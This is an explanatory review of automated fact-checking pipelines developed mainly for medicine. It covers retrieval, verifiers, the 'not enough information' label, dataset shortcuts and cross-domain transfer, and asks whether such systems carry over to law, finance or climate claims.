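# Do fact-checking systems built for medicine work in other fields, and what does a specialised corpus cost?

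## How a fact-checking pipeline works, and what medicine supplies it with

Automated fact-checking uses language software to judge whether a set of trusted documents supports a factual claim. Fact-checking comes from journalism, where people still do most of it by hand. Much of the research on automating it for specialist subjects has been in medicine. Vladika and Matthes (2023), in *Scientific Fact-Checking*, searched the literature for scientific datasets that include claims, evidence and verdicts, and found six, five on health and one on climate change. A law firm or a bank that wants such a system is therefore likely to start from a medical design, and has to work out how much of that design is specific to medicine.

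A *claim* is a single statement that someone can check against documents, and the *corpus* is the collection of documents the system searches for evidence. The *retriever* finds passages in the corpus that bear on the claim. The *verifier* uses those passages to label the claim supported, refuted or not enough information (NEI). The *pipeline* is the whole sequence of steps. *Grounding* means basing a verdict on identified documents instead of on what a language model retains from its training.

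### One claim, from blog post to verdict

The first example in *HealthFC*, a collection of 750 health claims (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2023), is the claim that regular vitamin C prevents colds, which has the verdict "refuted".

The first step, claim detection, finds the statements that can be checked. In a blog post that reads "I swear by vitamin C, it keeps colds away, and schools should hand it out," only the middle part is checkable. A further step, check-worthiness, selects the claims that merit the effort. The usual target is what Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, call an atomic claim, a verifiable finding about one aspect of one thing. They exclude opinions and split compound sentences. Real-world sentences are rarely so simple. For *CLIMATE-FEVER*, Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2020) gathered more than 3,000 statements about climate from the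 internet, and climate scientists judged that a reader could verify about half of them.

The retriever then searches the corpus. The older method matches words. Its standard form, BM25, scores a document by adding up a contribution from every word of the claim that occurs in it:

contribution = rarity of the word × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b × L))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length divided by the average length, and k and b are constants, commonly about 1.2 and 0.75. In a document of average length, one mention of "vitamin" counts 1.0 times the word's rarity, two mentions count about 1.4 times and ten count about 2.0 times, so repeating a word adds little to the document's score. BM25 is fast and needs no training. But a trial report that uses only the term "ascorbic acid" scores nothing for the words "vitamin C".

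Dense retrieval compares meanings instead. A language model turns the claim into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, having already done the same for every passage in the corpus. Training gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, and the retriever returns the passages whose vectors are closest in direction to the claim's, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them. "Ascorbic acid" and "vitamin C" should have similar vectors if the model was trained on enough medical text to learn that they are the same thing.

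Many systems run a fast search and then a slower one. In *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims*, Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2021) searched a corpus of COVID-19 papers with BM25 and had a language model re-rank the top 1,000. Re-ranking raised the share of relevant papers among the first ten from 67 to 80 per cent on a standard test set. Retrieval scores also depend on the size of the corpus. SciFact, the dataset Wadden and colleagues built, has 5,183 abstracts to search, whereas its successor SciFact-Open has 500,000 documents, according to *Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (2024). A good score on SciFact is therefore weak evidence that a system will retrieve well from SciFact-Open.

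The next step is passage selection. HealthFC articles average 59 sentences, of which human annotators marked only three or four as deciding the claim. Researchers call these passages *gold evidence*. The basic HealthFC system estimates the probability that each sentence is evidence and keeps up to five sentences that score above 0.5.

This step can change the verdict, as the vitamin C claim shows. Cochrane's *Vitamin C for preventing and treating the common cold* pools the placebo-controlled trials. (Cochrane is an international charity that compiles medical research findings.) Among 10,708 people in ordinary community trials, those who took vitamin C regularly were 0.97 times as likely to catch a cold as those who didn't. Among 598 marathon runners, skiers and soldiers on subarctic exercises, the figure was 0.48. Regular use also shortened adults' colds by about 8 per cent. These findings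 are all true and all appear in the same abstract. A verifier that receives the sentence about runners has decent grounds to answer "supported". If it receives only the sentence about shorter colds, it should answer NEI, because that sentence doesn't address prevention.

The verifier classifies whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither, a task called natural language inference. One way to build a verifier is to *fine-tune* a small language model, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task. Wadden and colleagues trained theirs first on a large set of Wikipedia claims and then on 809 scientific ones. When given the correct evidence, it labelled 82 per cent of claims correctly, compared with 68 per cent after training on the Wikipedia claims alone. The other way is to prompt a large general model. *Check-COVID* (2023) includes a typical prompt,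 with one sentence of instruction, one worked example for each label, and then the new claim and its evidence with the label left blank.

The two kinds of verifier can disagree a good deal. *FActBench* (Afzal, Vladika and Matthes, 2025) tested both on medical texts written by language models. On summaries of research papers, the prompted model accepted 97 per cent of the facts and the small inference model 85 per cent. Counting only the facts that both accepted gave 83 per cent, close to the 84 per cent given by annotators with medical backgrounds. On free answers written without a source document, the same count gave 31 per cent, while the annotators gave 63. Even within medicine, then, combining the verifiers matched expert judgement on one kind of text but not on the other.

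### Keeping score

Accuracy is the share of claims that receive the right label. It can make a poor verifier look good when one label is much more common than the others. In HealthFC, 423 claims are labelled NEI, 202 supported and 125 refuted, so a program that answered NEI every time would be right 56 per cent of the time without checking any claims.

Macro-F1 corrects for this by scoring each label separately and taking the plain average. A label's F1 is twice the number of claims the verifier correctly gave that label, divided by the sum of the number of claims it gave the label and the number that really carry it. For the lazy program, the F1 of NEI is 846 / (750 + 423), or 0.72, and the other two labels get zero. A second imaginary verifier, for comparison, is right on half the claims under each label and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other two labels.

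| | Always answers NEI | Right on half of each label |
|---|---|---|
| F1, NEI (423 claims) | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| F1, supported (202) | 0 | 0.46 |
| F1, refuted (125) | 0 | 0.36 |
| Macro-F1, out of 100 | 24 | 47 |
| Accuracy | 56% | 50% |

The second verifier has lower accuracy than the first but nearly double the macro-F1. Real systems have done better than both. The best system in HealthFC, which learned to choose sentences and give verdicts jointly, reached a macro-F1 of 67.5. The best system with a separately trained model for each step reached 65, but its verdict model reached 82 when given the gold evidence. That system therefore lost 17 points before the verdict step, and a builder who saw only the final score might well have tried to fix the verifier.

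### What a builder can adjust

A builder can adapt five parts of this chain to a field. Changing the corpus requires no training. The retriever may need a model trained on the field's own texts, and the verifier may need fine-tuning on claims labelled by experts. The prompts and their worked examples also take expert time, but far less. The fifth part is the abstention threshold, the confidence level below which the system gives no verdict.

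Prompts can contain a lot of field-specific knowledge. *MedSNIP* (2026), a current medical system, instructs its verifier to look for evidence that a statement is *wrong*, and to search whenever the statement contains doses, percentages or recent guidelines. If its confidence is below 0.50, the verifier should search again, and it may abstain. It should use PubMed for trials and drug mechanisms, and the open web for brand-name remedies. The underlying model may be entirely general, but somebody moving this system to tax law would have to rewrite much of the prompt.

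### What medicine has lying around

PubMed, the largest database of biomedical publications, provides free abstracts. These suit a fact-checking pipeline because they are short and usually contain the result. Wadden and colleagues' annotators found usable evidence in 63 per cent of the abstracts they examined, without opening the full papers.

Medicine also has controlled vocabularies, or fixed lists of approved terms. Indexers file PubMed articles under Medical Subject Headings (MeSH). The PubMed record for *Vitamin C for preventing and treating the common cold* (2005), an article with the same title as the Cochrane review, carries the headings "Ascorbic Acid" and "Common Cold / prevention & control", so a search by heading finds it whether the searcher says "vitamin C" or "ascorbic acid". The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) links many of these vocabularies. In *Faithful AI in Medicine*,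 Xie, Schenck and colleagues (2023) describe work in which researchers trained biomedical language models on UMLS and made them better at recognising medical terms and the relations between them. They caution that privacy rules keep most patient records out of reach, so medical models have learned mainly from published literature, which may not match daily practice.

Medicine also supplies systematic reviews, in which experts gather and weigh all the studies on a question. Wadden and colleagues labelled only the relation between a claim and one abstract, because labelling claims true or false overall would take such a review for each claim. HealthFC could give overall verdicts because experts had already weighed the evidence. Its verdicts come from Medizin Transparent, a project of Cochrane Austria, whose staff turn a reader's question into a precise one, search the research databases, have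 at least two people check the quality of the studies, and grade how strong the evidence is. A pipeline built on such material has to find and read a conclusion that a person or program would otherwise have to reach from the studies.

Finally, medicine supplies labelled claims for training and testing these systems. Most of these datasets are modelled on one from outside medicine, *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Its use of artificial claims made a large dataset possible. Annotators wrote short claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered many of them. *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (Kotonya and Toni, 2020) instead uses material that journalists had already published.

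| Dataset | Built by | Claims | Where the claims come from | What NEI means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Wadden and colleagues | 1,409 | Experts and students rewrote citation sentences from papers | The abstracts at hand hold no evidence on the claim |
| HealthVer | Sarrouti and colleagues | 1,855 | Annotators took them from search results about COVID-19 | This piece of evidence is neutral or irrelevant |
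| PubHealth | Kotonya and Toni | 11,832 | Fact-checking sites and news headlines | No such label; "unproven" is the nearest, beside true, false and mixture |
| HealthFC | Vladika and colleagues | 750 | Readers' questions and health news | Experts searched and found no studies, or only poor ones |
| FEVER | Thorne and colleagues | 185,445 | Annotators altered Wikipedia sentences | Nothing in Wikipedia settles it |
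| Climate-FEVER | Diggelmann and colleagues | 1,535 | Web pages, half of them from climate sceptics | None of five retrieved Wikipedia sentences settles it |

The NEI label in the last column means different things in different datasets. In SciFact, it means that a given set of abstracts lacks evidence on the claim, so a larger set might change the label. *SciFact-Open* (2022) formally defines every abstract in the corpus that offers no evidence on a claim as NEI for that claim. In HealthFC, the label means that medical knowledge is insufficient to judge the claim. A patient who asks about vitamin C would want to know which meaning applies, because the first is a reason to keep looking and the second is an answer. *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (2024) uses four health datasets but leaves out every NEI claim, which reduces HealthFC from 750 claims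 to 327.

A large dataset can still have weaknesses. About 4,100 of PubHealth's claims are headlines from Associated Press and Reuters, which Kotonya and Toni assumed were true and labelled as true. A model could score well on those claims by recognising a news agency's style.

### Checking an answer fact by fact

These parts now also check what chatbots write. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for cancer doctors. Its corpus consists of treatment guidelines for prostate and breast cancer, cut into overlapping pieces of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). A dense retriever trained on PubMed abstracts finds the seven pieces nearest to the question, and GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, writes an answer from them.

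GPT-4o then splits the answer into single facts, typically about seven. For each fact, the retriever fetches seven new pieces, and GPT-4o marks the fact true or false. It rewrites the false ones and checks them again, for at most three rounds, then rewrites the whole answer. There is no NEI label, so GPT-4o must mark a fact true or false even if the guidelines do not cover it. As an exception, the system may confirm details about the patient from the question itself.

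On 40 real cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists decide on treatment, checking improved half of the answers and made 7.5 per cent worse. On 60 test questions drawn from the guidelines, it improved 10 per cent and made none worse. The larger gain on the real cases is encouraging, because no guideline passage held a ready-made answer to them. However, one medically trained scientist rated those cases under supervision, while four physicians working independently rated the test questions.

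The system still missed about half of the false facts in both sets. The hallucination detection rate of up to 80 per cent in the paper's abstract comes from a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the 50 questions that the team used for tuning. GPT-4o caught 50 per cent of hallucinations on those questions, 38 per cent on the test questions and 25 per cent on the tumour board cases. These rates are not very reliable, because each set contained only a handful of hallucinations, 1 or 2 per cent of its 400 to 500 facts.

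Adding worked examples to the prompts made the system catch more false facts but also raise more false alarms. With no examples, 95 per cent of its alarms were justified, but it caught only 44 per cent of the false facts. With four examples per prompt, 61 per cent of its alarms were justified and it caught 78 per cent of the false facts. Vladika and colleagues preferred the second setting because the rewriting step can still dismiss a false alarm. They also compared their method with *self-refine*, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer. On a benchmark of guideline questions from 20 clinical areas, GPT-4o gained 2.9 points from self-refine and 1.1 from fact-checking. A much smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, gained 0.8 points from self-refine and 4.4 from fact-checking. For recent Gemini models the difference was not significant. Fact-checking used about ten times as many tokens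 as the first answer. With a strong model, then, the better argument for fact-checking is that a doctor can trace each fact to a guideline passage, because the evidence that it improves answers is weaker.

### Three things that "another domain" can mean

Researchers often report that a system did well or badly "on another domain", and the phrase covers at least three different moves.

The smallest transfer is to *another dataset in the same field*. SciFact and HealthVer both pair biomedical claims with abstracts of scientific papers, but their annotators followed different rules, especially for the label "not enough information" (NEI). A verifier moved from one to the other can therefore score lower even if it handles the medical content equally well.

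A system may also have to check claims written in a different style. Medical claims alone range from a researcher's one-line finding to a tweet that vaccines cause autism. HealthFC's claims are questions, whereas Kotonya and Toni discarded anything that ended in a question mark. Researchers also disagree about which claims are realistic. Wadden and colleagues call theirs natural because they derive from sentences that scientists wrote, but *Entity-based Claim Representation Improves Fact-Checking of Medical Content in Tweets* (2022) classes the same claims as synthetic.

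For a law firm or a bank, the most important move is from medicine to another field, where the documents, vocabulary and standard of proof may all differ.

These changes tend to arrive together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a failure. When Diggelmann and colleagues trained a verifier on FEVER and tested it on their climate claims, its accuracy fell by half. The evidence came from Wikipedia both times, but both the subject and the style of the claims had changed. A typical FEVER claim is that global warming threatens the grey wolf, while a typical claim from the web accuses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change of misleading humanity and also predicts a cooling period. Diggelmann and colleagues suspect that the change in style caused most of the drop. If they are right, a verifier trained on realistic claims about another subject might have done better on the climate claims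 than one trained on tidy sentences about climate.

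## Three views on moving a pipeline to a new field

The verifier that Diggelmann and colleagues trained on Wikipedia claims lost half its accuracy on claims about the climate. One remedy is to retrain it on climate claims. Another is to keep it unchanged and search climate research instead of Wikipedia. A third is to discard it and give the claims and evidence to a large general model. Researchers have defended each remedy as the way to move a pipeline to a new field, but hardly anyone supports only one, and some of the best evidence for each comes from people who lean towards another.

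### Rebuild most of it

The argument for rebuilding is that a verifier can learn *shortcuts*, accidents of a dataset that let it guess the label without weighing the evidence. Training adjusts the model until it gives the right labels, and it can do this using any feature of the data that predicts them. Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, found a shortcut in SciFact. In the usual training format, every NEI claim has an empty evidence field and every other claim has some text, so a model can identify NEI claims by checking whether the field is empty. The models that Kumar trained on SciFact labelled all its NEI test claims correctly but did badly on HealthVer, where NEI claims come with relevant but inconclusive passages.

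If a verifier can fail when moved from one medical dataset to another, moving it to a field as distant as tax law looks risky, especially as its excellent scores in medicine would not reveal the problem. In *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023) tested verifiers across datasets from six domains and concluded that the models overfit, meaning that they learn the peculiarities of one training set and do worse elsewhere. The obvious remedy is to label claims from the new field, but Pan and colleagues describe this work as slow, costly and often biased.

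Unfamiliar language is another obstacle. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector trained to spot false statements in chatbot answers. When applied to SciFact, it rejected nearly all the claims, apparently because its training data lacked their technical vocabulary and hedged phrasing. A model first trained on PubMed texts did best. The test set had only about a hundred claims, so the ranking is rough, but it suggests that a builder may have to replace the underlying language model as well as the labelled examples.

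Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested whole pipelines. The pipeline that did best on SciFact had a macro-F1 of 70 there and 31 on ClimateCheck, a dataset that pairs social media posts about climate with scientific abstracts. They conclude that a system's rank on one benchmark does not reliably indicate its general ability.

*CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) gives a reason why even a model that read medical evidence perfectly would fail in law. A legal claim that was true in 1990 may be false today because a court has since overruled the decision behind it. The dataset, which contains everyday claims about United States Supreme Court rulings, therefore has the label "overruled" alongside "supported" and "refuted". A medical pipeline has no such label, so if it retrieved the old ruling, which plainly supports the claim,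 it would label the claim "supported". Better training on medical claims wouldn't prevent this error, because the rule for judging a claim from a document is different in law. Putta and colleagues call general-purpose checkers "inadequate" for law.

### Change only the corpus

Stammbach, Zhang and Ash (2021), in *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking*, took a pipeline built for Wikipedia claims and changed only the corpus. Other researchers had usually taken the corpus as given and improved the pipeline.

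One example is the claim that global warming is driving polar bears toward extinction. When the pipeline drew its evidence from Wikipedia, it picked out sentences about habitat destruction, bees and extinction in general, and its verdict was "not enough information" (NEI). When it used the same verifier with a collection of scientific abstracts, it picked out a statement that polar bears will largely disappear from the southern parts of their range by mid-century, and the verdict changed to "supported". On SciFact as a whole, accuracy rose from 39 per cent with Wikipedia to 60 per cent with the abstracts. The pipeline scored about 39 per cent with no evidence at all.

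On this view, a verifier can work without knowledge of the field because it only has to recognise when a passage supports a claim, and that relation may be much the same in climate science as in an encyclopaedia. The errors across the tests by Stammbach and colleagues fit this view. Most were NEI verdicts on claims that should have been marked "supported" or "refuted", and the verifier seldom confused those two labels. A model that couldn't follow scientific prose ought to have made both kinds of mistake.

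Work by Deka and Singh (2026) suggests that the documents have to match the claims quite closely. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, they found that evidence from PubMed helped language models with claims drawn from research abstracts but could mislead them on wider public-health claims, for which the deciding evidence was often in news reports, policy documents or expert guidance. A medical corpus can therefore be unsuitable for checking some medical claims. Defenders of this view would take the finding as support, since the results again depended on whether the documents suited the claims.

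Changing the corpus also has practical advantages. Vladika and colleagues point out that documents are easy to update, while further training is expensive, and impossible if the model's owner keeps it closed. A bank whose rules change every year can replace the rulebook without hiring someone to train a language model.

*VerifAI* (2026) presents an open-source question-answering system for biomedicine and extends the argument to business. Retrieval, answer writing and verification are separate modules, and its developers expect "straightforward adaptation" to law, finance and regulation. This is more a design aim than a finding, because the evaluation used biomedical questions. Adaptation also depends on the user having a stable corpus and verification labels, and the need for labelled claims from the new field supports a good part of the case for rebuilding.

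### Let a general model do the judging

Defenders of the third view think a large general model and a prompt are enough for judging evidence. Such models have learned from text in most fields, including law and finance, and the prompt can tell them what each label means. A law firm could add the label "overruled" by writing a sentence of instruction, while a conventionally trained verifier would need new examples. Defenders also argue that a model that hasn't been trained on a dataset's labelled claims has had less opportunity to learn shortcuts from accidental patterns in that dataset.

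Ortega and Gómez-Pérez (2025), in *SciClaims*, make a limited version of this case. Their system uses a small version of Llama 3, an open general model, to extract claims from a text and judge them without training on labelled claims (*zero-shot* use). At verifying claims, it scored 68 out of 100 on SciFact, against 73 for MultiVerS, a system trained on that dataset. It was much further behind on FEVER's Wikipedia claims. Ortega and Gómez-Pérez take the narrower gap on SciFact as a sign that the approach is promising in specialised fields.

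Their results support a better argument, which is that training may offer only a small advantage in a field new to fact-checking, where there are normally few claims to learn from. The general model did about equally well on both datasets. The gap narrowed because the trained system did much worse on SciFact, which has less than a hundredth as many training claims. Scientific claims may also be harder, so the shortage of training claims may not be the whole explanation.

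*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) found that three fairly small general models, used zero-shot, far outscored an inference model trained on non-medical text at judging biomedical claims. This result looks stronger than the earlier comparison's but needs more caution, because much of the margin probably reflects the rule for turning the inference model's scores into verdicts. The rule allowed a verdict of "not enough information" (NEI) only when the scores for support and contradiction were almost equal, and half the claims were NEI.

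On this view, the remaining uses for specialised training are mainly commercial and legal. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) say that judging biomedical evidence well takes leading models such as GPT-5. They consider these prohibitively expensive, so they built small specialised models as a substitute. Amatya and Setty (2026), in *Multilingual Fact-Checking at Scale*, describe a commercial service that uses compact trained models because it must check many claims quickly in many languages. Kumar adds privacy and control as reasons. A hospital may be unable to send its records to an outside company, and that company may change its model without notice, so earlier results can't be reproduced. A law firm with confidential files has the same two problems.

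Kumar doesn't concede that general models judge better, though, and his best small model also outscored GPT-4o and GPT-5. On SciFact, its lead over GPT-4o came entirely from the NEI label, where the shortcut operates, but on HealthVer it was well ahead without that help. Kumar ran both general models with minimal reasoning, and newer models have since replaced them, so the result may not last. Deka and Singh likewise got their best verdicts from small biomedical classifiers, but the top one read only the claim and no evidence, which suggests that it had learned what false health claims tend to sound like.

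The more lasting objection is that a model may answer from memory rather than from evidence. Given no evidence for or against the claim that statins increase blood cholesterol, GPT-4o answered "refuted", although the correct label was NEI. The answer is pharmacologically correct but fails as fact-checking because no document supports it. In law, the remembered fact may be a precedent that a court has since overruled, so the same behaviour could produce an answer that is wrong as well as unsupported.

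### Where the views fit together

Part of the disagreement disappears once one asks which component each group has in mind.

| Component | Rebuild | Change the corpus | Use a general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Replace | Replace | Replace, or search the web |
| Retriever | Retrain on the field's texts | Keep | Use a standard search |
| Verifier | Retrain on newly labelled claims | Keep | Substitute a general model |
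| Labels | Redefine for the field | Keep | Redefine in the prompt |

Stammbach and colleagues based their case on changing the corpus, while Pan and colleagues based theirs on testing verifiers. A new corpus could produce a large gain even if the verifier remained worse than one trained on the field. The fall that Usmanova and colleagues recorded between SciFact and ClimateCheck is also weaker evidence for retraining verifiers than it first appears, because verdicts improved considerably when they replaced the retrieved passages with gold evidence. They name retrieval as the main bottleneck, and someone could cite the same experiment to argue for spending the whole budget on documents and search.

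A general model still needs a corpus. SciClaims searches several million PubMed abstracts, which its builders filtered by the papers' influence. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) compares models working from memory, with web search and with selected evidence, judging them against verdicts from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. It finds that models need selected evidence to check political claims reliably, even when they can reason at length and search the web. Putta and colleagues found something similar in law, where GPT-4o did worse with open web search than without it because the search returned precedents of little authority.

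Putta and colleagues, who argue most firmly that law needs its own fact-checker, also used a general model to build their dataset. They first tried to find contradictory rulings with a standard inference model, but its output was unusable. They then gave a general model pairs of claims with the dates of the rulings, and checked its proposed overrulings against court records. The general model did some of the legal reading, but under rules and checks they had designed for law.

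*Fact Checking Beyond Training Set* (2024) takes a middle position, keeping the usual division between retriever and verifier but proposing methods for adapting both to a new field. A builder could also combine a general model with a carefully chosen corpus and expert-defined labels. Most of the researchers above could accept that design, though they would disagree about how well it would work without further training and what to spend money on first.

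### The questions that divide them

Six questions remain, and a builder's choice depends on the answers.

- Does a verifier trained in one field judge claims in another? If it does, most of the case for labelling new claims falls away. Pan and colleagues report poor transfer overall, but also that training on a very large set of Wikipedia claims carries over fairly well to real-world ones.
- Do general models suffice? They would have to match trained verifiers on accuracy and also keep to the documents supplied, as the statin example shows.
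- Is a new corpus enough by itself? Stammbach and colleagues obtained good results on scientific claims, but none of their corpora did much for claims from presidential debates.
- Does search survive a change of vocabulary? A member of the public says that the Supreme Court banned school prayer, while the ruling says that "state officials may not compose an official state prayer". If the retriever can't connect the two, the quality of the corpus and the verifier hardly matters.
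- Does "supported" mean the same thing across fields? If it doesn't, a pipeline with a new corpus may find the right document, read it correctly and still give the wrong verdict.
- Who pays, and for what? Rebuilding takes the time of experts who label claims. A new corpus needs licences and upkeep. A general model needs little money at the start, but its owner charges for every claim checked for as long as the service runs.

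## Does a verifier trained in one field judge claims in another?

A verifier trained in one field usually judges claims in another badly, but the change of field explains less of the failure than one might expect. Verifiers fail in much the same way when trained on one medical dataset and tested on another, and one team produced a complete failure without changing the claims. Much of the trouble comes from training on too few claims and from training data that misrepresents the "not enough information" (NEI) label. Someone building a verifier for a law firm or bank can partly correct both faults with claims from outside law or finance.

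### Eleven datasets and one small model

In 2023, Pan and colleagues ran the widest test, using eight collections of claims from six domains: Wikipedia, climate, science, health, an internet forum and questions from real users. Three of the collections came in two versions, one with a few sentences of evidence for each claim and one with a longer passage, making eleven datasets in all. For each dataset, they trained a copy of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model with 355 million parameters, to label a claim from its evidence. They then tested each copy on the other datasets without further training. Because the evidence was supplied with each claim, any failure in these tests comes from the verifier, not the search.

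Eight of the eleven datasets use all three labels. For each of these, Pan and colleagues compared a verifier trained on the dataset's own claims with the best verifier trained on any other dataset. The best verifier trained on other data scored 20.8 per cent lower on average, which appears to be a relative fall, equal to about 16 points of macro-F1. More than a third of that gap comes from PubHealth, where a verifier scored 72 when trained on PubHealth's own claims and at most 22 when trained on another dataset. Without PubHealth, the average gap is 11 to 12 points. Someone building a verifier would probably see a larger gap, because they wouldn't know in advance which outside dataset would work best.

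The table gives macro-F1 out of 100 for the versions with short evidence. The bottom row, calculated from the share of each label, is the score a program would get by giving every claim the most common label.

| Trained on | Training examples | Tested on Climate-FEVER | Tested on SciFact | Tested on PubHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 145,327 | 48.7 | 56.2 | 21.6 |
| PubHealth | 8,370 | 24.2 | 42.0 | 72.1 |
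| Climate-FEVER | 6,140 | 62.5 | 39.4 | 8.5 |
| SciFact | 868 | 32.5 | 54.3 | 4.5 |
| Nothing (one label for all) | 0 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 |

Medical training barely helped verifiers judge climate claims. The verifier trained on SciFact scored 32.5 on them and the one trained on PubHealth scored 24.2, compared with 62.5 for one trained on climate claims. A program that always answered NEI would score 26, since 64 per cent of the climate examples carry that label.

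The SciFact column fits this pattern less well. A verifier trained on Wikipedia claims scored 56.2 there, slightly above the 54.3 of the verifier trained on SciFact itself, probably because SciFact's 868 training examples are too few for this model. Even on SciFact's own test claims, the SciFact verifier reached an F1 of only 18 for refuted claims. Pan and colleagues also ran a simpler test without the NEI claims, in which it scored 34 on FEVER, about what a program gets by giving the same answer to every claim. Since the verifier seems to have learned little from SciFact, its poor score on climate claims is weak evidence about how much medicine and climate science differ.

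### Size, evidence and the awkward third label

Pan and colleagues attribute much of FEVER's success to its size. To test this, they retrained every verifier on only 800 examples. FEVER lost its lead, and datasets of real-world claims became slightly better training sources than datasets of claims written by annotators.

The conclusion is plausible, but this check is a poor test of it. With 800 examples, the FEVER verifier scored 16.7 on FEVER itself, which is the score for giving every claim the same label when the three labels are equally common. The climate verifier scored 26.1 on climate claims, so it too was probably giving every claim one label, NEI. The SciFact verifier scored higher on those claims, at 30.5, but several of the models hadn't learned the task in their own field or any other, so this doesn't show that medical abstracts teach a model more about climate than climate claims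 do.

In the full-size results, FEVER was the best outside source for climate claims, although Diggelmann and colleagues suspected that its tidy, artificial claims prepare a verifier badly for real ones. It was well ahead of PubHealth, whose claims are real but concern another subject. Averaged over pairs of datasets, verifiers trained on artificial claims scored 37 per cent below the home level when tested on real ones, while those trained on one set of real claims scored 56 per cent below it when tested on another. The artificial datasets are far larger, so these results do not show that artificial claims are better for training. But unnatural-looking claims are not a good reason to reject a large general dataset.

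The length of the evidence made a surprisingly large difference. A verifier trained on FEVER's claims with short evidence scored 56 on SciFact, while one trained on the same claims with whole Wikipedia paragraphs scored 28. Training on short evidence was better even when the test supplied whole abstracts (45 against 22). A verifier seems to learn to judge claims better when it doesn't also have to find the deciding sentence in a long passage. Long evidence was hardest on the climate claims, where each passage is a handful of separately retrieved sentences that may contradict one another. Even a verifier trained on the climate claims themselves scored only 45 with these passages, compared with 63 with single sentences.

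Much of the remaining loss involves NEI. Refuted claims had the lowest F1 in almost every test, which Pan and colleagues attribute to confusion with NEI. Trained human annotators also find the two hard to tell apart. When Pan and colleagues dropped the NEI claims and trained verifiers to choose between two labels, the FEVER verifier scored 87 on SciFact and 80 on climate claims. Two-label scores run higher for any verifier because guessing is easier. Still, the PubHealth verifier, which had scored below the always-NEI level on climate claims, now reached 62, compared with about 41 for a constant answer. Only 4 per cent of PubHealth's examples are NEI, so its verifier had little training on the label that most of the climate examples carry. The three-label scores can't separate differences in how two teams use a label from differences between medicine and climate science.

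### How a verifier learns to look for an empty field

Kumar's experiments of June 2026 show how badly NEI can mislead a verifier. Both of his datasets, SciFact and HealthVer, are biomedical, so the subject stays roughly constant. He tested three small general models and BioLinkBERT, an even smaller model pretrained on biomedical papers. He fine-tuned each model on 1,008 examples from one dataset and tested it on both, then repeated this with 1,008 examples from the other.

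A model given only SciFact's gold evidence can learn to label a claim "not enough information" (NEI) whenever the evidence field is empty, because NEI claims have no gold evidence. In Kumar's training set, the field was empty for all 243 NEI examples and for none of the other 765.

A model can therefore get a quarter of the examples right by answering NEI whenever the field is empty. It doesn't learn to recognise relevant but inconclusive evidence, because none of the examples contain any. SciFact's test claims have the same defect, so the rule works there too and the model scores 100 on the NEI label.

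In HealthVer the evidence field is never empty, so the rule never applies. After training on SciFact, BioLinkBERT correctly labelled only one of HealthVer's 727 NEI claims. It labelled 647 of them supported and 79 refuted, as if any text in the evidence field must either support or refute the claim.

| Model (macro-F1) | SciFact training, SciFact test | SciFact training, HealthVer test | HealthVer training, HealthVer test | HealthVer training, SciFact test |
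|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 88.4 | 44.4 | 65.2 | 69.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 86.4 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 59.2 |
| BioLinkBERT | 87.5 | 31.5 | 62.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.8 | 43.2 | 53.6 | 37.9 |

Mistral-7B, the best of the four, fell from 88.4 to 44.4 when it was moved from SciFact to HealthVer. GPT-4o scored 53 on HealthVer with no training. Mistral-7B scored 69.3 in the other direction, from HealthVer to SciFact. Kumar argues that the number of examples can't explain the drop, because it was the same in both directions, and that a difference between the datasets would have hurt both directions equally. He concludes that training on sound data gives "robust cross-domain transfer".

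Mistral's results on HealthVer support the explanation that training on SciFact teaches a shortcut, which is to label a claim "not enough information" (NEI) when its evidence field is empty. The Mistral trained on SciFact scored 11 points lower than one trained on HealthVer on supported claims, 9 points lower on refuted claims and 43 points lower on NEI claims. The evidence for robust transfer from HealthVer to SciFact is much weaker. SciFact's NEI test claims also have empty evidence fields, so a model that has learned to weigh evidence only has to notice that there is none. After training on HealthVer, Mistral scored higher on SciFact than on HealthVer itself, which suggests that SciFact is an easy test. Qwen trained on HealthVer reached only 37.9 on SciFact, lower than its score when trained on SciFact and tested on HealthVer. Both datasets are biomedical, so neither set of results shows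 whether a medical verifier would work in law or climate science.

Qiu, Han and Huang had isolated the cause a month earlier. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), they kept SciFact's supported and refuted examples comparable and varied only the text that accompanied the NEI claims. One version used a fixed marker meaning "no evidence". Another used passages found by BM25, which shared many words with the claim but didn't settle it. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model often used as a verifier, on the version with the marker. It recognised NEI perfectly when the test also used the marker, but its F1 for NEI fell to zero when the test used the BM25 passages, even though the field, dataset and labels were the same.

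The same verifier was also confident when it was wrong. On 54 NEI cases that human annotators had checked, it labelled none correctly and gave the correct label an average probability of 1.3 per cent, so an abstention threshold wouldn't have caught these errors. Training on unrelated passages raised the share it labelled correctly to 22 per cent, and training on the BM25 passages raised it to 69 per cent.

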